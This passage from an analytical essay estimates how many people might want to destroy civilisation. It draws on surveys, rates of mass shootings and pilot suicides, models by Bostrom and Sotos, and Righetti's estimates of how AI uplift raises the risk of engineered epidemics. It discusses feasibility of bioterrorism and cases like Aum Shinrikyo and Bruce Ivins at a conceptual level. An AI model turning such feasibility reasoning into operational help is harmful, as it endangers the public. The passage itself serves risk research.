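where *t* is the true share, *c* is the share of careless respondents and *y* is the share of those who tick "yes". Once *t* falls much below *c* × *y*, which is 1 per cent in this example, the survey mostly measures carelessness.

Surveying more people doesn't help, because the proportion of careless respondents stays the same. Researchers can add trick questions and drop anyone who fails them. But if only one person in a million holds an attitude, they would have to cut careless respondents from 2 per cent of the sample to about two in a million for even half of the "yes" answers to be real.

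Two per cent is a modest assumption. In an opt-in online survey by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of Americans under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Young people also score highest on the need for chaos, and some of that pattern may come from false answers like these.

Arceneaux and colleagues found direct signs of the problem in their data. Their Medium Chaos group, which made up between 15 and 21 per cent of each country's sample, also tended to choose the middle answer to unrelated questions. In Britain and the United States, its members were more likely to admit not taking surveys seriously. The researchers left most of this group out of their interpretation.

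They kept the High Chaos group, but its answers also give some reason for doubt. The researchers asked people in Britain and the United States about six political statements, and in both countries the High Chaos group agreed with all six more than the Low Chaos group did. Seven of those twelve differences could easily be due to chance, but the Americans in the High Chaos group were more likely to want all immigration stopped and also more likely to say that the death penalty is never justified, an unusual pair of opinions. People who agree with any statement they are shown would produce the same pattern. The High Chaos group was also about twice as large in the Canadian and Australian samples as in the British and American ones, but a different survey company recruited each pair, so the difference may be between the companies' volunteers rather than between the countries.

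Some people tend to agree with any statement, so Petersen and colleagues wrote a version of the scale with two extra statements on which agreement counted against a need for chaos. The spread of scores hardly changed, which suggests that habitual agreement does not explain the overall results. The check is weaker for the few people with the highest scores, because someone who answered 6 to all nine statements would still average about 5 after the two extra answers were reversed.

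Insincerity can also hide the motive, since someone planning mass murder has strong reason to deny it and may not fill in surveys at all. The surveys are too small to rule out a rare motive. Even if all 10,921 Americans in the eight surveys had answered truthfully and none had wanted everyone dead, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about one in 3,600.

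### Whether extinction would be good

Psychologists have asked more directly about human extinction, though mainly to find out how bad people think it would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78 per cent chose "bad". The other 22 per cent include anyone who was indifferent, so they can't all be counted as supporters of extinction.

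In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people what they would think if humanity went extinct within the next 100 years, and offered a middle answer.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

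This seems to be the closest any published survey has come to asking ordinary people whether humanity should end. The three "good" figures represent 12, 13 and 17 people. Some of these 42 may hold views like those of Benatar or the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, and others may have been joking or clicking at random. Nobody asked them whether they would help cause extinction. If even one of the 42 would, that would imply a motive rate thousands of times higher than the figures usually discussed.

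Another experiment by Schubert and colleagues gives an idea of how many strange answers to expect. They asked 257 British people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Seventeen per cent did not rank them in that order. A few of them may have thought that a smaller population would be better, or that a quick end for everyone would be kinder than leaving survivors in the ruins. But when the researchers asked another group the same question about zebras, 10 per cent gave an unexpected order. Very few Britons are likely to wish zebras harm, so much of that 10 per cent is probably confusion or haste, and some of the 17 per cent probably is too.

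Most people in these experiments also thought that the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead was worse than the step from 80 per cent to extinction. Among the Britons who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23 per cent thought the step to extinction was the worse one. The researchers found that these answers reflected concern for the victims rather than indifference to extinction. When people read that humanity would have a very long and much happier future if it survived, 77 per cent thought the step to extinction was worse.

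Philosophers have come up with most of the arguments for extinction, so their opinions would be especially useful here. Torres invited them to take an anonymous survey of about 50 questions, publicised in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* One item stated that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A commenter pointed out that this could mean either better than nothing or better than a world with people in it, and a philosopher could accept only the first. Others complained that many questions called for predictions nobody could make. The results do not seem to have appeared, and a list of Torres's publications up to 2025 includes no paper about them. Even if published, they would not show how common the view is among philosophers, because participation was voluntary and those with strong feelings about extinction had more reason to take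 part.

Many more people expect humanity to end than want it to. After the pandemic, YouGov found that Britons were less sure than in 2016 that humanity would last. In Coleman and colleagues' first American sample, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the typical Chinese respondent said 15 per cent. But 63 per cent of the Americans in that sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Gloomy forecasts therefore can't be used to estimate how many people want the end, because most people who make them don't want them to come true.

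### What killers do

Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer. Nobody has ever had a weapon that could kill everyone, so the best available evidence comes from people who killed as many strangers as they could.

An airline pilot alone at the controls has something a little like Torres's doomsday button, because he can kill everyone on board within minutes if he is willing to die with them. Investigators have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for at least six airliner crashes between 1982 and 2015, involving Japan Airlines, Royal Air Maroc, SilkAir, EgyptAir, LAM Mozambique and Germanwings. But Egyptian officials blamed a mechanical fault for the EgyptAir crash, and Indonesian investigators could not determine the cause of the SilkAir crash.

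The other group is much larger. The Violence Project, an American research organisation, counted 172 people who carried out public mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, each with at least four deaths. The table gives both counts as rates, based on rough average numbers of pilots and American adults over each period.

| | Airline pilots, worldwide | Public mass shooters, United States |
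|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6 in 34 years | 172 in 54 years |
| Average population | About 200,000 pilots | About 190 million adults |
| Rate per year | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 60 million |
| Rate over a lifetime | 1 in 38,000 (30-year career) | 1 in 1 million (60 adult years) |

The first yearly rate is six crashes divided by 6.8 million pilot-years (200,000 pilots over 34 years). Leaving out the two disputed crashes would lower it by a third. With so few cases, one more or one fewer changes the rate substantially.

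Both figures may greatly overestimate the share of people who want civilisation destroyed. A suicidal pilot may care only about his own death and give little thought to the passengers. Many mass shooters hate a particular school or workplace, and some want fame, which requires an audience. Someone willing to kill four people, or even 150, also may not want to kill eight billion.

The figures may also be too low. Airlines screen their pilots for mental illness and usually put a second pilot beside them. The crash count leaves out unexplained losses, such as Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which vanished in 2014 with 239 people on board. The shooting count leaves out attackers who used bombs or vehicles, killed fewer than four people, or were caught by police in time. A mass shooter also has to get a gun, make a plan and go through with it at close range, and some people who could never do that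 might be willing to kill by pressing a button.

The pilots' yearly rate is about 50 times that of the shooters. This may be partly because pilots have the means at hand every working day, so an impulse lasting a few minutes is enough. If so, the motive rate would be higher for a weapon that was quick and easy to use. But the pilots are a small and unusual group, nearly all men, and the gap may also reflect who they are.

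Bostrom has suggested that more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction. The lifetime rate for mass shooters is almost exactly one in a million, which makes his figure look reasonable if the weapon is a bomb that destroys one city. At least some of the people who shot strangers in schools and shops would probably have used such a bomb.

The comparison is much weaker for a weapon that kills everybody, because the relevant group would be mass killers who want all of humanity dead, as Eric Harris wrote that he did. Nobody knows what share of mass killers want this, but if it were one in a hundred, the rate would fall to one in 100 million, or about 80 people in the world today. The known plots suggest a lower limit of roughly one in 500 million. About a dozen people carried out Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and two founded RISE, while more than seven billion people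 have been adults at some time since 1970. This estimate counts only people who actually tried, and it includes followers of Asahara who may simply have been obeying him.

These are lifetime rates, and few people stay murderous all their lives. If the typical would-be destroyer were dangerous for only one year out of 60, the share of people ready to act at any moment would be one-sixtieth of the lifetime rate.

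## How a rare motive becomes a large risk

If one person in a million would destroy civilisation given the chance, about 8,000 such people are alive today. The danger they pose depends on how many people have the means and how much damage each could do.

### Ease and destructiveness

By Bostrom's definition, a technology is a Type-1 vulnerability only if the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely under today's limited policing and weak global governance. The classification therefore depends on the state of the world as well as on the technology. If policing improved, a technology could stop being a Type-1 vulnerability even if it remained as powerful as before.

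The more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to use. Bostrom compares three imaginary inventions:

- "Very easy nukes": any fool can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.
- "Moderately easy nukes": five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons.
- "Moderately easy bio-doom": five semi-skilled people work for a year to make a disease that can kill billions after a single release.

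Bostrom is sure that the kitchen-sink bomb would be a Type-1 vulnerability, and he thinks the disease would be one too. The moderately easy bomb might not be, since most cities would probably survive, though it would make a rich terrorist group much more dangerous. The bulky bomb and the disease take the same amount of work, but it would take hundreds of successful teams to bring down civilisation with the bomb and only one with the disease.

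He thinks the disease would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, and points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. This is good evidence that somebody would use the bomb, but weaker evidence that somebody would release a disease that kills billions, because al-Qaeda wanted a world to govern and Asahara expected his followers to survive.

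Some technologies might destroy civilisation without anyone intending it. Bostrom calls this a Type-0 vulnerability and gives the example of a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Responsible scientists would carry it out after the usual checks, so the risk would not depend on how many people want civilisation destroyed.

### Counting the attackers

The number of people with both the means and the motive is a product of four factors:

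expected attackers = population × capable share × motive rate × overlap factor

The capable share is the proportion of people who could carry out a civilisation-ending act if they chose to. The overlap factor is the motive rate among capable people divided by the motive rate in the general population. If the overlap factor is 1, capable people are as likely as anyone else to want civilisation destroyed.

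Suppose the world has 8 billion people, the motive rate is one in a million and the overlap factor is 1. If one person in 100,000 is capable, there are 80,000 capable people and 0.08 expected attackers. Each capable person has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 80,000 are harmless is 0.999999 to the power of 80,000, or 92.3 per cent. That leaves a 7.7 per cent chance of at least one attacker.

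| Capable people | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 8 million | 8 | 99.97% |
| 80 million | 80 | Almost 100% |

While few people are capable of an attack, doubling their number almost doubles the chance that at least one of them will attack. Once there are 8 million such people, an attack is already almost certain, so doubling their number hardly changes the chance.

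A much rarer motive can still be dangerous if enough people are capable of acting on it. If only one person in 100 million wanted everyone dead, the expected number of attackers among 80 million capable people would be 0.8, and the chance of at least one would be 55 per cent. At one in 500 million, roughly the lower limit inferred from the known plots, the chance would still be 15 per cent. With 80,000 capable people, the chance would be below one in a thousand at either rate.

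The overlap factor can change these figures as much as the motive rate can. Training might deter people who hate humanity, or a few of them might seek it out. If capable people were a hundredth as likely as others to have the motive, 80 million of them would be no more dangerous than 800,000 people with the same abilities who had the motive at the usual rate.

The people capable of using a weapon are hard to count even when only governments own it. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch nuclear weapons extended several ranks down the chain of command. More officers were physically able to launch them than were authorised to. During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the briefcases that controlled the Soviet arsenal.

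Similar arithmetic applies to people who mean well. If many scientists each decide on their own whether to publish a dangerous discovery, the chance that at least one publishes it approaches certainty as their number grows. Bostrom calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse" when the scientists share the same goals but judge the evidence differently. One optimistic scientist who published the discovery could give everyone in the apocalyptic residual the means to destroy civilisation.

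### When one attacker is not enough

A single attacker is enough only if one attack can kill about 1.2 billion people, which is Bostrom's threshold. The table shows how many separate attacks it would take to kill that many. It also shows how many people would have to be capable of an attack for us to expect that number of attackers, assuming a motive rate of one in a million and an overlap factor of 1.

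| Deaths in each attack | Attacks needed | Capable people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| 10 million | 120 | 120 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 12 million |
| 1.2 billion or more | 1 | 1 million |

The table illustrates Bostrom's trade-off. If a weapon kills ten times as many people per attack, only a tenth as many people need access to it to cause the same number of deaths. The table counts only direct deaths and assumes one attack per attacker. Famine and economic collapse might bring civilisation down sooner, but governments would probably respond to the first few attacks by arresting suspects and seizing materials.

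Luck matters much less when many attackers are needed, because of the law of large numbers. If 1,200 are needed, there will almost never be enough when the expected number is 1,100, and there almost certainly will be when it is 1,300. For a weapon that needs only one attacker, the expected number may be well below one, and the outcome depends mostly on chance.

These calculations also assume that people decide independently. If some attackers imitate others, attacks will come in clusters. For a given expected number of attackers, clustering makes both no attackers and very many attackers more likely. This slightly lowers the risk from a disease that needs to be released only once, but it may raise the risk from bombs that each destroy one city.

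The share of people with the motive to carry out an attack depends on how much effort it takes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses terrorism cases and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long people who wanted to cause an epidemic would keep trying. It concludes that roughly half would give up each time the required effort doubled. Of those willing to work for a month, about 32 per cent would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. If a weapon takes a year to make instead of a month, fewer people will be able to make it, and fewer of those who want to use it will keep working until it is finished.

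### Models of how long civilisation would last

Two writers have used this kind of reasoning to explain why humans have found no sign of civilisations on other planets. If Earth is not unusual, the galaxy should contain many civilisations, and their apparent absence is called the Fermi paradox. Joshua Cooper argues in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) that every species able to travel in space soon destroys itself. He reasons that the computers a species needs to build rockets also allow it to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that eventually one of its members uses that knowledge to design a disease that kills everyone.

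John Sotos (2019) models a similar idea mathematically in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He wanted to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once it can send signals into space. This length of time is L in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations that humans might detect. In his model, *E* is the number of people able to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year.

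1. The chance that one capable person does not end civilisation in a year is 1 − P.
2. The chance that none of the E capable people does so in that year is (1 − P)^E.
3. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey).
4. When P is small, this is very close to e^(−EPy).
5. Setting that equal to one half gives the median survival time, y = 0.69/(EP).

The average survival time is about 1/(EP), which is longer than the median because a few lucky civilisations last a very long time.

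Sotos based *E* on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in which 179,765 people had written five or more papers on genetics. The results depend heavily on *P*.

| Yearly chance per capable person (P) | Median survival |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | About 390 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3,900 years |

Sotos concludes that human civilisation can expect to last for decades to centuries, even if *P* is optimistically low.

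The figure is best read as a guess about a future in which any experienced geneticist could end civilisation. Writing five genetics papers does not show that a person could do so, and many co-authors of such papers never handle a dangerous microbe. *P* has to include both the chance that a capable person tries and the chance that the attempt works. If one attempt in ten worked, a *P* of one in 10 million would mean that one capable person in a million tried each year.

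The rates of known killings make the shortest of these lifetimes look too pessimistic. About one in 60 million American adults commits a public mass shooting each year. If *P* were one in 10 million, a geneticist would be six times as likely to end civilisation in a given year as an American adult is to commit such a shooting. If *P* were equal to the shooting rate, the median lifetime would be about 230 years. If only one mass killer in a hundred wanted everybody dead, the median would be about 23,000 years, even assuming that every attempt succeeded.

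The formula keeps *E* constant, but the argument for restricting access is that *E* will grow. Suppose the number of capable people doubles every ten years. With a *P* of one in a billion, the median falls from 3,900 years to about 80, by which time roughly 48 million people would be capable. A low motive rate gives little lasting protection if access keeps growing that fast. The steady doubling is an assumption, and it would have to stop eventually because the world's population is finite.

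### A lasting trait or a passing state

Sotos's formula gives each person the same chance of ending civilisation every year. Under this formula, a geneticist who has been harmless for 30 years is as likely to attack in the next year as a colleague who has just qualified. This makes sense if the motive comes from temporary conditions such as psychosis, grief or humiliation. If the motive is a fixed trait, people who have been able to attack for years and haven't are probably harmless, and most of the later risk comes from people who have only recently gained the ability.

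Suppose a technology becomes available to 100,000 people. Each year 10,000 more people learn to use it and 10,000 retire, so the number of capable people stays at 100,000. The motive rate is one in a million.

If the motive is fixed, the risk depends on how many different people have the means at some point. Over 50 years that is 600,000 people, the original 100,000 plus 500,000 newcomers. The expected number of attackers is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 45 per cent.

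If each person with the means to attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the risk depends on the number of such people multiplied by the number of years they have the means. For 100,000 people over 50 years, that is 5 million person-years, so the expected number of attackers is 5 and the chance of at least one is 99 per cent.

Most of this difference comes from using "one in a million" for two different things. In the second calculation it is a yearly rate, so the total chance for a person who stays capable for ten years is about one in 100,000. If the total chance over those ten years were one in a million, the yearly rate would be one in 10 million, and the risk over 50 years would be 39 per cent. Anyone who uses a lifetime rate in a yearly formula will therefore greatly overestimate the danger. If a tenth of Sotos's geneticists are replaced every year, treating one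 in 10 million as the share who have a fixed trait, instead of as a yearly chance for each person, would increase the median survival time from 39 years to about 375.

The two assumptions also imply different timing. If the motive is fixed, the original 100,000 people include 0.1 expected attackers on the first day, and newcomers add only 0.01 a year. A technology that suddenly reaches millions of people would then be most dangerous just after its release, though an attacker might need time to prepare. If the motive comes and goes, the danger continues at the same level for as long as people have access, and checking them once when they qualify would miss those who develop the motive later.

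Aum's scientists seem to have acquired the motive inside the cult. The founders of R.I.S.E. had it before they looked for recruits, though nobody knows how long their motive would have lasted.

### A model that separates the experts from everyone else

A single value for *E* treats everyone as either fully capable or not capable at all. Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, instead divided people by training when he estimated the risk that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model multiplies the number of people with enough money and training, the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who would also succeed in practice, the yearly chance that such a person tries, the chance that the virus spreads widely, and the number of deaths.

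He estimated that about 89,000 people worldwide could engineer such a virus, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000. This is about half of Sotos's figure, though the two counts include different people. He put each person's yearly chance of trying at about 0.3 in a million for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 0.03 in a million for science graduates, and 0.01 in a million for everyone else. From these figures he calculated a 0.15 per cent yearly risk of an epidemic.

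Righetti then considered future AI systems that would provide "uplift", meaning they would increase a person's ability to cause harm. He assumed that they would enable another 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work and would also help attackers plan. These assumptions raised his estimate of the number of capable people to about 981,000 and of the yearly risk to about 1 per cent. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work, and their median estimates were slightly lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

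In Righetti's estimates, the number of capable people grew elevenfold, but the risk grew only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people had less training, and he assumed they were less likely to try than the biologists. He also assumed that AI help would double the rates for the two less-trained groups. The overlap factor may therefore change as a technology spreads. Its average may fall as access reaches less specialised people, but some of them may become more willing to try because success looks possible.

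Low yearly risks add up over time. At 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in 50 years is about 7 per cent. At 1.05 per cent, Righetti's more exact figure for the AI scenario, it is about 41 per cent. But his range for that scenario runs from 0.15 to nearly 13 per cent a year, which would put the 50-year chance anywhere from about 7 per cent to near certainty.

These epidemics would also be much smaller than the disasters Bostrom has in mind. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, and 480 epidemics of that size would kill 15 per cent of humanity. Someone willing to cause one of them may not want civilisation to end, so Righetti's motive rates are not estimates of omnicidal intent.

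### Not knowing the rate

Nobody knows the value of *P*, and using an average of its possible values can make survival look much less likely than it is. Suppose *P* is the same for everyone and is equally likely to be one in 10 million or one in a billion. The table uses Sotos's figure of 179,765 capable people.

| | Survival for 100 years | Survival for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| P is certainly 1 in 10 million | 17% | Almost 0% |
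| P is certainly 1 in a billion | 98% | 84% |
| P is one or the other, with equal probability | 57% | 42% |
| P is certainly the average of the two | 40% | 0.01% |

The third row is the average of the first two. It is higher than the fourth because greater danger barely lowers the chance of survival for a civilisation that is already almost sure to fall, while much lower danger can raise it a lot. Mathematically, the survival curve is convex in *P*, so the average of its values is higher than its value at the average *P*.

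This applies only to uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares. If the rate were known and half the geneticists were more dangerous than the other half, civilisation would certainly face the dangerous half, and its chance of survival would be the 40 per cent in the last row.

Allowing for uncertainty can make survival look less likely, because people seldom use the average as their best guess. Someone who thinks in powers of ten might choose one in 100 million, which is midway between the two possibilities on that scale. That guess gives an 84 per cent chance of surviving for 100 years, compared with 57 per cent when uncertainty is included. Over 1,000 years, however, it gives a lower chance, 17 per cent compared with 42.

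The effect weakens Sotos's explanation of the Fermi paradox. He calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain, because half of those left perish in each median period. This assumes that all civilisations have the same median. Suppose instead that *P* is one in 10 million in most civilisations, but a hundred times lower in one civilisation in a thousand. After 80 of the usual medians, about one civilisation in 1,700 would survive, nearly all of them from the safer group. Even a few safe civilisations would contradict Cooper's stronger claim that every civilisation destroys itself.

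If civilisation survives, that is also evidence that *P* is low. In the example with two possible values, the probability that *P* is the lower one rises from 50 to 86 per cent if civilisation survives for 100 years with this many capable people. Survival so far provides little evidence of this kind, because few people, if any, outside governments have had the means to destroy civilisation.

Technology may never allow individuals to destroy civilisation. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls simple, immensely destructive methods that governments could hardly control "recipes for ruin". He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. If that is right, the number of people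 able to end civilisation may stay close to zero however advanced technology becomes.

Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one intense spark with a little added oxygen could set the planet's surface alight. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, the number of people able to do this would jump from zero to nearly everyone, instead of doubling every decade.

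Nielsen argues that such a disaster could be easy to cause on Earth even though none has happened by accident. Accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the science can look directly for the dangerous ones. He adds that whether a recipe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a microbe causes a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. The number of people capable of causing such a disaster could therefore fall as well as rise.

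### Halving the number of attackers

Bostrom thinks a government would reduce the danger only a little by making fewer people want destruction. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by 5 or 10 per cent.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. If an invention let an ordinary person easily kill at least a million people, he thinks it might be about equally likely to let them kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore also very uncertain. He suggests treating it as log-uniform, meaning it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

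Let *N* be the number of attackers with access to the technology, and suppose the number of attackers needed is log-uniform over *k* orders of magnitude, from 1 to 10^k.

1. Civilisation falls if N is at least as large as the number needed.
2. The chance of that is log10(N)/k.
3. If N is halved, the chance becomes log10(N/2)/k.
4. Since log10(2) is about 0.301, this equals (log10(N) − 0.301)/k.
5. The chance has therefore fallen by 0.301/k.

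The fall is 10 percentage points if *k* is 3 and 5 points if *k* is 6. The number of attackers required would range from 1,200, if each attack killed a million people, to one, if each killed 1.2 billion. That range is just over three orders of magnitude, so the fall would be slightly less than 10 points.

Bostrom's figure can also be read as a share of the existing risk. The reduction is then 0.301/log10(N), where N is the number of attackers, which gives 10 per cent for 1,000 attackers and 5 per cent for a million. A motive rate of one in a million implies 8,000 people, and if all of them had access, the reduction would be 7.7 per cent. Both readings therefore support his figure as long as there are many attackers.

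The figure is an average over many possible technologies, and the benefit in any single case could be much larger or smaller. Halving the number of attackers from 2,000 to 1,000 would save civilisation if destroying it took 1,200, but not if it took only one.

Bostrom's estimate does not apply when attackers are very scarce. If 80,000 people are capable of an attack and one person in a million has the motive, halving the motive rate reduces the chance of at least one attacker from 7.7 to 3.9 per cent. For a weapon that needs only one attacker, that removes almost half the risk. Efforts to change people's minds are therefore most useful while few people have the means to attack.

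The expected number of attackers, *N*, is the product of four factors, so halving the number of people with access reduces it as much as halving the motive rate does. If Bostrom is right that halving the residual would achieve little, a rule that kept a dangerous technology from only half of its potential users would achieve just as little.

Access may still be the better target, because it can vary far more than the motive. Reducing the number of people capable of an attack from 80 million to 80,000 would make attackers 1,000 times rarer, and nobody knows how to do the same to the motive. Bostrom accepts that at first only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use a new technology. Closer screening of job applicants could then noticeably reduce the risk for several years, until the technology became easy enough for everyone else to use.

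## Whether those who want it could do it

An overlap factor of 1 would mean that virologists are as likely as anyone else to want civilisation destroyed. The most serious objection to the case for restriction is that the factor is actually far lower, because people who would destroy civilisation are rarely able to. If so, many more people could become capable of it without any of them attacking.

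David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term survival, told the AI news site Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He answered that "most people don't want to do terrorism" because they are busy. Transformer's article, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, adds that people who do want to commit terrorism rarely have the biological expertise and resources for a deadly attack.

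### Why motive and ability may rarely meet

Engineering a dangerous virus takes years of training. Someone who hates everyone, hears voices or wants to die would find it hard to finish a doctorate. If most would-be destroyers are dangerous for only a year or so, many will have recovered before they finish training.

People with the necessary skills usually have a salary, colleagues and work they care about. Having such a job may make someone less likely to decide to end the world, though the thought of losing it won't stop someone who has already decided. Laboratories are also shared, so other people may notice strange orders, long nights alone or alarming talk.

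Kallenborn and Ackerman think a plotter would probably need a team. He would also take a risk each time he tried to recruit someone. Suppose he needs four helpers, and each person he approaches has an even chance of going to the police. If he asks only four people, the chance that none of them reports him is one in 16, and all four still have to agree to help.

These are all plausible reasons for an overlap factor below 1, but nobody has measured how large their effect is.

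### Why they may meet more often than chance

The overlap factor can also be worked out from the other direction:

overlap factor = share of people with the motive who are capable ÷ share of everyone who is capable

This gives the same number as the usual definition, because both compare how many people have the motive and the ability with how many would have both by chance. It also makes it easier to see the danger that someone with the motive will set out to acquire the ability. Suppose that 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people have the ability and 8,000 have the motive. By chance, we would expect 0.08 people to have both. If one of the 8,000 goes to university to learn how to destroy civilisation, and succeeds, there is one attacker and the overlap factor is 12.5.

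If 80 million people were capable of an attack, 80 of them would be attackers by chance alone, and one more person who trained in order to attack would make little difference. Such people therefore matter most while a technology is still scarce, which is also when limits on access are most likely to work.

Righetti's estimates for epidemics also imply a high factor. He thought that a biologist with a doctorate was about 30 times as likely to try to cause one in a given year as someone with no scientific training. But his figures are for attempts, and experts may be more willing to try simply because they are more likely to succeed, so the figures don't show that biologists are more hostile to humanity.

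Groups can also bring motive and ability together. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists joined for yoga and visions and became willing to kill inside the cult, so a survey of young Japanese chemists in 1985 would not have identified them as dangerous.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

An insider already has the training, the equipment and the trust of colleagues. The best-known suspected case is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland.

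In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Ivins had done it alone. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

Genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of spores in Ivins's care. Records showed that he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. He also had a history of serious mental illness. The FBI suggested that he had hoped an attack would rescue a troubled vaccine programme by reminding the government why it needed one.

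Several of his colleagues did not believe it and doubted that he could have prepared the spores unnoticed. Many other people had access to material from the flask. In 2011 a US National Research Council committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but could not by itself establish their origin. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit.

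If Ivins was guilty, long training, a respected career and watchful colleagues all failed to stop a man with the means to kill. The case suggests that the overlap factor for murder is not zero. But it is weak evidence about the factor for ending civilisation, because some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and the motive the FBI proposed depended on the government and its vaccine budget surviving.

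### Tacit knowledge

Even an attacker with the right books may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. A cook can read that she should knead dough until it is ready, but she learns what "ready" feels like by handling it.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biology depends on practical skill more than outsiders realise. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques were published decades ago, but biologists still learn by watching somebody experienced and then failing many times, much as plumbers and surgeons do. Olvera's example is the pipette, a very precise eye dropper that every biology student uses. Results depend on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid, the speed of the hand and the humidity, and some students need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How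 AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, points to the difficulty of turning theory into practice. Part of that difficulty is knowing why one experiment failed and how to fix the next.

Small difficulties add up when an attacker has to overcome all of them. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera imagines a plan with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that all seven work is 0.5 to the power of 7, or less than 1 per cent.

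This calculation allows only one try at each step. An attacker who could try each step three times would have an 87.5 per cent chance of getting past each one and a 39 per cent chance of getting past all seven. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a good deal of lack of skill, as long as the attacker has money for materials and nobody interrupts him. That is one reason occasional police attention may have hampered Aum so much.

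Aum is the usual evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Its chief biologist had done graduate research on viruses, but the cult asked him to work with bacteria and their toxins, and none of its biological attacks is known to have hurt anyone. Its chemists, who were working closer to their own training, made a nerve agent that killed people. This suggests that a scientific education helps much less outside the field a person has practised in.

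Some of Aum's failures had causes other than a lack of practical skill. The group used a vaccine strain of anthrax, which no amount of manual skill would have made deadly, and secrecy and the fear of a raid both disrupted its work. Better advice might have prevented some of these failures, so Aum's case doesn't show that advice is useless to people without practical experience.

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, think people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak, who with their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so security shouldn't depend on attackers being inexperienced. This disagreement is partly about the attacker's aim. Basic skills might be enough to hurt people,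 but creating a disease that ended civilisation would probably require much more skill.

### Three ways to end the world

Kallenborn and Ackerman have made the most systematic study of what a terrorist could do to humanity as a whole. They describe three pathways.

The first is an attack that causes the catastrophe itself. Of the weapons that exist now, the two researchers think only engineered microbes are even plausibly within reach of a small group, because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. Such a disease would still have to overcome natural limits on how deadly and contagious a microbe can be, as well as quarantines and vaccines. In their article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, they write that a group would probably need "historically unique" resources.

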